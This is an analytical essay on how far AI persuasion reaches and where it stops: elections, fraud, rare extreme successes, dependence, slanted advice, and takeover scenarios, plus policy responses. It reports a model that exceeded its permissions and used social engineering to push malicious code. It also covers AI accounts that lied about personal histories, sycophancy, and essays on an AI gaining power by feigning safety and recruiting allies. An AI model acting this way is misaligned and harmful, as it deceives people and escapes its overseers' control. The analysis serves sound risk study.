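Suspicion may do more to stop people from starting a conversation than to protect them during it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach (2026)* found that Americans and Britons considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when its purpose was to persuade. They also seemed less willing to take part, though the drop was statistically significant only in Britain. The estimates for the two countries were too close to show a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't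 measure how many would have ignored the chatbot after learning its purpose. If, for example, disclosure halved both the share of people who engage and the effect on those who do, total influence would fall by three quarters.

Counter-arguments can undo persuasion, as AI corrections did for conspiracy theories in tests by Costello and colleagues. In ordinary politics, the correction would usually have to come from a rival. If two equally persuasive campaigns each engage a random 1.7 percent of voters, only about 0.03 percent of voters hear from both, although the campaigns may still cancel out in the vote count because each wins over some people the other didn't reach. A rival helps even less against covert argument, because nobody knows there is anything to answer.

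### The secret experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, which Linch discusses, tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. It took place on a forum called Change My View, where users award a point called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers gave up their plan to publish it.

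The study is useful mainly because nobody paid the readers for their attention. The AI accounts competed with human replies and ranked at about the 98th percentile. This makes it hard to argue that AI persuades only people who are filling in a survey.

But Change My View is an unusually favourable place to persuade people. Those who post there have asked for opposing arguments and are expected under the rules to be open to changing their minds, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people elsewhere would consider an AI's arguments. Users can also award a delta for a small change of view, and a delta doesn't show whether the change lasted.

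The percentile doesn't fairly compare the AI with skilled humans either, because many human comments are casual or arrive after the discussion has moved on. A better test would randomly assign each post a quick reply from either the AI or one of the forum's most successful users. Some accounts also invented personal histories, so nobody can tell how many deltas were due to the arguments rather than the lies. Even taken at face value, the result left about 2 percent of users ahead of the AI, so the AI's performance wasn't superhuman.

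### The search for effects in the world

Tadepalli argues that AI's influence is not yet visible, though perhaps it should be if AI can beat the best human persuaders in text and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

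Tadepalli and Simon both think the main obstacle is getting people's attention. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon thinks changing a view somebody already holds is even harder, and expects these limits to hold back good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as bad ones.

The election results are weaker evidence than they seem. AI-generated advertisements differ from the conversations in which AI beat experts in experiments. Polls would also already have reflected any changes of mind before the final survey. Even if a party's chatbots had texted every voter in the country, a 1.7 percent reply rate and a 21-point effect would have moved the result by less than 0.4 points, which a four-point polling error would easily hide. The midterms therefore support the claim that attention limits AI's influence, but they provide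 almost no evidence about how persuasive AI is once people are listening.

Adoption is also at an early stage. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of campaigns that were still experimenting with chatbots to text voters. One candidate who used them, a West Virginia Democrat, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and said the choice was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Reply rates could rise as campaigns learn to use chatbots better, or fall if voters tire of such texts.

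Successful covert influence is hard to detect. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, which may have been the clumsiest. Ordinary polls are also too small to reliably detect a 1-point shift like the one in the eight-week experiment. Doing so by comparing two polls would take about 39,000 respondents in each.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a possible example that the *Washington Post* uncovered. A man used AI to build a website, the Ballot Brief, to influence what chatbots tell people about elections. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. The site's owner reached voters without persuading them to visit it. The tests are good evidence of reach, but nobody has shown that the site changed any votes.

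The British government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit more people and state-linked groups using it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, but notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence was.

We can't treat the difficulty of detecting successful covert persuasion as evidence that it is happening, because then no result could count against it. Campaigns could provide better evidence by texting voters and randomly assigning those who reply to either a persuasive conversation or one unrelated to politics. If 40 percent of a 21-point effect survived for a month, a survey of about 600 people in each group would probably detect the surviving effect. Multiplying that effect by the reply rate would give the campaign's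 overall effect on the voters it texted.

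## What ceilings imply for the risk of AI manipulation

Whether a ceiling on persuasion protects people depends on the harm. A fraudster may make a lot of money by persuading one person in 10,000, but a political campaign with that success rate would fail. In some accounts of AI manipulation, harm requires a large average effect, while in others it requires only a few unusual successes, or no more skill than chatbots already have.

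| Account of harm | Ceiling that would block it | What else could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging mass opinion | A low average effect across the population | Attention, forgetting, rival campaigns |
| Fraud | A success rate too low to cover the cost of trying | Checks on payments |
| Pressure on a few people with authority | Almost no success with anyone who can act alone | Rules that require several approvals |
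| Harm to vulnerable users | Almost no effect on the most susceptible people | Safeguards in the chatbot |
| Dependence built over months | A low limit on attachment | Boredom, other relationships |
| Slanted advice from a widely used model | A low limit on trust | Audits, competing advisers |
| An AI gaining power through human allies | Too few useful recruits before somebody notices | Exposure, other people's resistance |

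### Elections and fraud

A low ceiling offers the most protection against attempts to swing mass opinion. In the earlier example, a campaign gained 1,360 supporters by texting a million voters. If all of them would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin among those million voters changes by 0.27 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Closing a five-point gap would mean switching 2.5 percent of the voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, so even the most skilled persuader could not close that gap through these texts alone.

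Covert argument in a chatbot that people already use avoids this limit, though the average shift in the eight-week experiment was only about 1 point. Posting in bulk is also cheap, and the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* warns that large volumes of modestly persuasive content make coordinated campaigns harder to identify. But volume doesn't guarantee readers. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

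Whether fraud is profitable depends on cost as well as skill. If a conversation costs c and a successful one brings in v on average, fraud pays whenever the success rate exceeds c/v. Suppose v is $1,000. A human fraudster whose time costs $5 per conversation has to fool 1 person in 200 to break even, while an AI that costs 10 cents per conversation has to fool only 1 in 10,000. The AI could therefore make money even if it were much less persuasive than the human.

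Fraud might remain profitable even when listeners are careful. If people give an investment a 1 percent chance of being genuine and must be 95 percent sure before they send their savings, the Bayesian limit for false claims means a fraudster can succeed with at most about 1 in 1,900 of them. The human fraudster would lose money at that rate, but the AI could profit even at a fifth of it. Banks may be able to do more than listeners, because delaying a large payment reduces the amount stolen whether a human or an AI did the persuading.

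### Why a low average doesn't rule out rare successes

Suppose an AI asks 10 million different people to do something extreme, and 1 in 100,000 agrees. The expected number of people who agree is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

If those 100 people move the full length of a 100-point scale and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.001 points. The standard errors in persuasion experiments are hundreds of times larger than that, so an experiment could find no effect, which would be true of nearly everyone, and miss the 100 people who changed.

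Looking directly for extreme cases would also take an enormous study. If none of n people agrees, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. If an AI had asked every one of them to commit an extreme act and they had all refused, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 27,000, or 375 people in 10 million. Researchers couldn't ethically test most of the acts people worry about.

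Small improvements in persuasion might greatly increase the number of these rare successes. Suppose people's reactions follow a normal distribution, and only those more than 4.26 standard deviations above the average agree, which is about 1 in 100,000. If a better persuader raises everyone's reaction by half a standard deviation, anyone who started more than 3.76 standard deviations above the average now agrees, which is about 830 of the 10 million instead of 100. But nobody knows the shape of the real distribution so far from the average. If the original 100 would have agreed with anyone who asked, a better persuader might not convince anyone else.

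The calculation also assumes 10 million different people. If susceptibility is a stable trait, an AI that contacts the same million people ten times each may win over only 10 of them.

A hundred people scattered across a country can't decide an ordinary national election. Manipulating them is still dangerous if the harm falls on them, as when a chatbot talks someone out of necessary medical treatment, or if one person can do great damage alone. It could also be dangerous if the AI puts them in touch with each other. A random hundred people are not much use for most other purposes. If 1 person in 5,000 has access worth exploiting, and such people are as susceptible as everyone else, the expected number of them among the hundred is 0.02.

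### People with authority

A persuader who needs someone with access would do better to choose targets than to wait for one to turn up. The AI Security Institute reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it had permission to do. It used social engineering (deceiving people to get past security) to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The average person's resistance is irrelevant in a case like this, because only one person's decision matters.

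Requiring several approvals can help even if each individual is fairly easy to persuade. Suppose ten officials can each authorise something dangerous, and a persuader has a 1 percent chance with any of them. The chance that at least one gives in is 9.6 percent. If two must agree, the persuader's chance of success falls to 0.4 percent. This calculation assumes that the officials make mistakes independently, which may not be true if they all consult the same AI.

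*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the danger of AI persuasion may come from an adviser whom it is in people's interest to trust, rather than from the salesman they tend to imagine. ("Misaligned" means that the AI has goals its developers didn't intend.) To catch the manipulation, people would have to notice that one piece of advice was off and care enough to look into it, while most incentives pushed them to believe the AI. Leaders have always had biased advisers, and they cope by listening to several and checking what they can. That works less well when a subject is too complicated for the leader to follow even with help from rival advisers.

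Some claims also become true because people believe them. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the example of convincing each general that all the others support a coup. If each general will join only when most of the others do, everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes, and a message that changes everyone's expectations at once could move them from one to the other. The Bayesian limits on persuasion don't apply here, since they assume that a claim's truth doesn't depend on how many people believe it. The generals' best protection is probably to talk to one another without going through the AI.

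### Vulnerable users and dependence

Many reports describe people developing or deepening delusions during long conversations with chatbots, which journalists often call "AI psychosis". A chatbot doesn't need to be a skilled persuader to have this effect, because users put up little resistance when it confirms a belief they already lean towards. Linch counts this sycophancy as persuasion even if the model has no goal, because training can favour flattering models without anyone planning it.

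It is hard to tell how many of these cases chatbots caused. A typical estimate is that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. At that rate, 25,000 of 100 million users would become ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would be talking to one at the time. If chatbots increased the risk by 2 percent, 500 more people would become ill, but researchers could not detect the increase from individual stories. They would have to compare similar people who use chatbots different amounts, or study what happens when a company changes a model's behaviour.

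Ordinary users may be vulnerable too. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI manipulation on 233 people making financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The experiment is evidence that manipulation can steer everyday choices, but it was too small to measure harm that affects one user in thousands.

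When people depend on an AI, its influence comes more from the time they spend with it than from its skill at persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people are hard to sway in short exchanges with strangers, but that friends and partners probably influence them much more, and that existing methods of persuasion provide little of this personal attention. An AI could therefore have a large effect without superhuman ability if people spent a lot of time with it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day spends about 1,560 times as long with it in a year as participants spent in the 14-minute experiments. The effect won't be nearly that many times as large, but 14-minute experiments can't measure how large it will be.

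The AI Security Institute has studied longer relationships. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a December 2025 talk, Gausen described patterns resembling addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models with a moderate level of relationship-seeking behavior. That looks like a ceiling on one technique, since more of this behavior seems to put people off. It is less reassuring about dependence overall, because a developer could find the most effective level by trial and error and then improve other features. That people sought more companionship while enjoying it less also suggests that boredom may not protect them from a companion as well as it protects them from a song.

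### Slanted advice

Whoever controls a widely used model could influence its users without winning any arguments. If people trust a chatbot's recommendations, a company could have it favour one of two equally good products, newspapers or policies. A ceiling on persuading people who resist hardly matters here, because users have no reason to resist, and the main protection is that somebody might notice the bias.

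Individual users probably won't. Suppose an honest model would recommend each of two products half the time, and the slanted one recommends the company's favourite 52 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, someone would need about

(2.8/0.02)² × 0.25 = 4,900 answers.

A user who asked once a week would need 94 years to collect the answers an auditor could collect in an afternoon. But the auditor would have to know which question to ask and what an honest model's answers would look like. In politics, knowing what honest answers look like is the harder requirement, because people disagree about what counts as unbiased advice.

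A larger slant is more valuable to the company but easier to detect. If the model recommended the favourite 60 percent of the time, about 200 answers would be enough to detect the slant. Audits could therefore keep the slant small, but among 100 million people making a choice, even a 2-point slant would change up to 2 million recommendations.

### How an AI could gain power through human allies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from an online forum, argues that an AI could take over a country without mind control. It would only need to help human allies do what Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did. Since people have already done this, the AI wouldn't have to be much better than the best humans.

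The essay answers several objections. One is that dictators have to work with other powerful people. The essay replies that Stalin could still order the construction of an atomic bomb, and that modern surveillance would make subordinates easier to control. Another is that dictators may have been lucky. The essay replies that Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait for a crisis or help to create one. An AI could also support many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay cites users with AI psychosis, some of whom have wrecked their lives in ways that served a chatbot persona, as evidence that enough people would cooperate.

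The essay began as a reply to a friend who held that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that an opportunity to gain power rarely lasts because rivals see it too. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, people respond to a new form of attack, or even to strange events they can't explain, so societies push back while an attempt is still under way.

A simple model can bring out what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each attempt to put an ally in power succeeds with chance q. Each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the whole scheme, after which nobody falls for it again. The chance that the AI ever succeeds, even with unlimited attempts, is

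q / (q + (1 − q)d).

If q is 0.1 percent and d is 1 percent, the chance of success is about 9 percent. If society notices 10 percent of failures instead, the chance falls to 1 percent. The portfolio of allies therefore helps much less than the essay suggests if a single failure can expose the others. But a better persuader might also be harder to catch. Doubling q to 0.2 percent and halving d to 0.5 percent would raise the chance of success from 9 to 29 percent, so a modest advantage over humans could matter a great deal.

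These numbers are invented, and history is of limited help in choosing better ones. Revolutions happen often enough to show that societies don't always react in time. But would-be dictators often fail, and most of the successful ones had armies, parties or foreign backers that the essay's AI would have to acquire. Exposing a scheme may not end it, since plenty of people supported Hitler after he had published his plans.

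The evidence from AI psychosis is weaker than the essay claims. Someone who is losing touch with reality may be devoted to a chatbot, but is unlikely to be good at running a secret political organisation. The essay predicts that smarter models will affect healthier people too, which is possible, but there is little evidence for it. One commenter imagines a more practical scenario, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI wins the loyalty of several talented people and gets them to work together. The commenter adds that the young professionals who would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to attachment to chatbots.

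The essay also suggests that an AI might need to win over only the head of an AI company, since these leaders already expect AI to turn out well and their products reach hundreds of millions of users. But a leader still depends on boards, engineers and security staff, so needing several people's approval offers protection here too. That protection is weaker if all these people rely on the same AI for advice.

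Another commenter asked what an AI would do with political power if it still needed humans to run the economy. Someone replied that it would convince everyone its goals were safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. They added that, ironically, people would probably behave much the same way if the AI really were safe. It would then be hard to recognise the AI's persuasion as manipulation until it was too late, which is a reason not to rely on society to notice.

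### Forethought's case for concern

In December 2026, Linch set out a broader argument, again for Forethought. It has five premises, which in shortened form are:

1. AI persuasion is well within the human range today.
2. It can go significantly beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover.
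4. Persuasion at or above the level of the best humans could be catastrophic in other ways.
5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract its effects.

Linch uses "superhuman" to mean meaningfully better than the best people on several important dimensions, such as an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch doesn't assume hypnosis or hidden flaws in the human mind, so Caplan's doubts that ten words could be fatal don't undermine the argument.

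The first premise is well supported. Linch places mid-2026 systems between expert and peak human level in laboratory tests but rates them much lower outside the laboratory, partly because sales, marketing and similar fields have adopted AI no faster than other office work. Programmers, by contrast, adopted AI very quickly once it was good at programming. Adoption rates are useful evidence of ability, but they also depend on trust, the law and whether customers will talk to a machine.

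The second premise combines a claim about the ceiling with a forecast. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that the ceiling for short text conversations is well above what expert humans achieve, and Binder's argument about mutually beneficial deals gives some reason to expect the same elsewhere. But nobody has shown this for diplomacy or building a movement. Progress in these areas may also be slower because feedback takes longer. If it takes six months to find out whether a relationship gave an AI influence, developers can learn from the results only twice a year, even if they run a million relationships at once.

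The third premise depends on which abilities arrive first. Persuasion matters most to an AI that is clever enough to want power but still needs people to act for it. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, an AI may have other routes to power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* likewise expects an AI to find much faster ways to gain power than recruiting politicians. But an AI that did its own research might still need people to leave it alone, and persuading people to do nothing is usually easier than recruiting them for a coup.

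The fourth premise can still hold even if the ceiling is close to the human level. Linch's examples are AI that misleads people just when they need good judgment to handle more powerful systems, and AI that locks in preferences people would have abandoned on reflection. AI could do both through slanted advice and people's dependence on it, with no more skill than current models have. This is the strongest part of the argument, though it is uncertain how bad the outcome would be. Small errors of belief might cancel out if people use many competing AIs, or they might all lean the same way if most people use one company's model.

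Audits of advice, limits on payments and rules requiring several approvals would be worth having even against persuaders no better than today's, so the case for them doesn't depend on the premises about superhuman ability. Those premises matter more for deciding how much to sacrifice for protection, for example whether to slow the development of persuasive models.

### How companies and governments treat manipulation

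OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to test before it releases a model. The original beta version listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second version dropped persuasion in April 2025. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stated that persuasion "risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't specify which criteria they failed.

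The definition of severe harm alone excludes a lot, because it requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hundred ruined lives would fall far short, and so would a stolen election unless it led to deaths or economic losses on that scale. At $1,000 per victim, fraud would need at least 200 million victims to reach $200 billion. An AI takeover would certainly qualify, and OpenAI's list of abilities for further research covers some of the abilities that could contribute to one, including deception that undermines safeguards and social engineering in long autonomous operations. The list contains nothing obvious about slanted advice or emotional dependence.

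To address persuasion, OpenAI instead forbids the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions across society. That argument is reasonable for propaganda, which spreads through many companies' products, but less convincing for dependence on OpenAI's own chatbot, where the company controls the model and has the records. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion, and quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

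OpenAI may soon change the policy again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. The reason was the hacking ability of its Astra model, not persuasion. OpenAI still judged the model against the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as an ability that calls for extra precautions once a model reaches a critical level. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. This covers mass influence and pressure on important people better than harm to a lonely user, which may not involve anyone misusing the model.

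Both companies judge manipulation mainly by its consequences. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024), written at Google, argues that existing safeguards prioritize the outcome of persuasion, and proposes looking at the mechanisms as well. It also describes new risks from AI's ability to respond to people and sustain long conversations. For example, a rule about mechanisms could forbid a chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving, even without proof that this had hurt anyone.

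The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation based on both method and outcome. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Unlike OpenAI's definition, the Act can apply when only one person is harmed, such as a fraud victim or a vulnerable user. It probably wouldn't cover a 2-point slant in product recommendations, because the harm to each user is too small. It could also be hard to apply to manipulation that uses true but selected facts, since a regulator would have to show that the selection was deceptive.

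The AI Security Institute studies how well AI can influence people but doesn't decide what to allow. Its experiments provide much of the best evidence on average effects, but rare and slow harms are more likely to appear in the records of companies whose chatbots millions of people use every day. A company could search those records for signs of severe dependence or delusion, follow up with users who agreed to take part, and let outside researchers check how many cases it counted.
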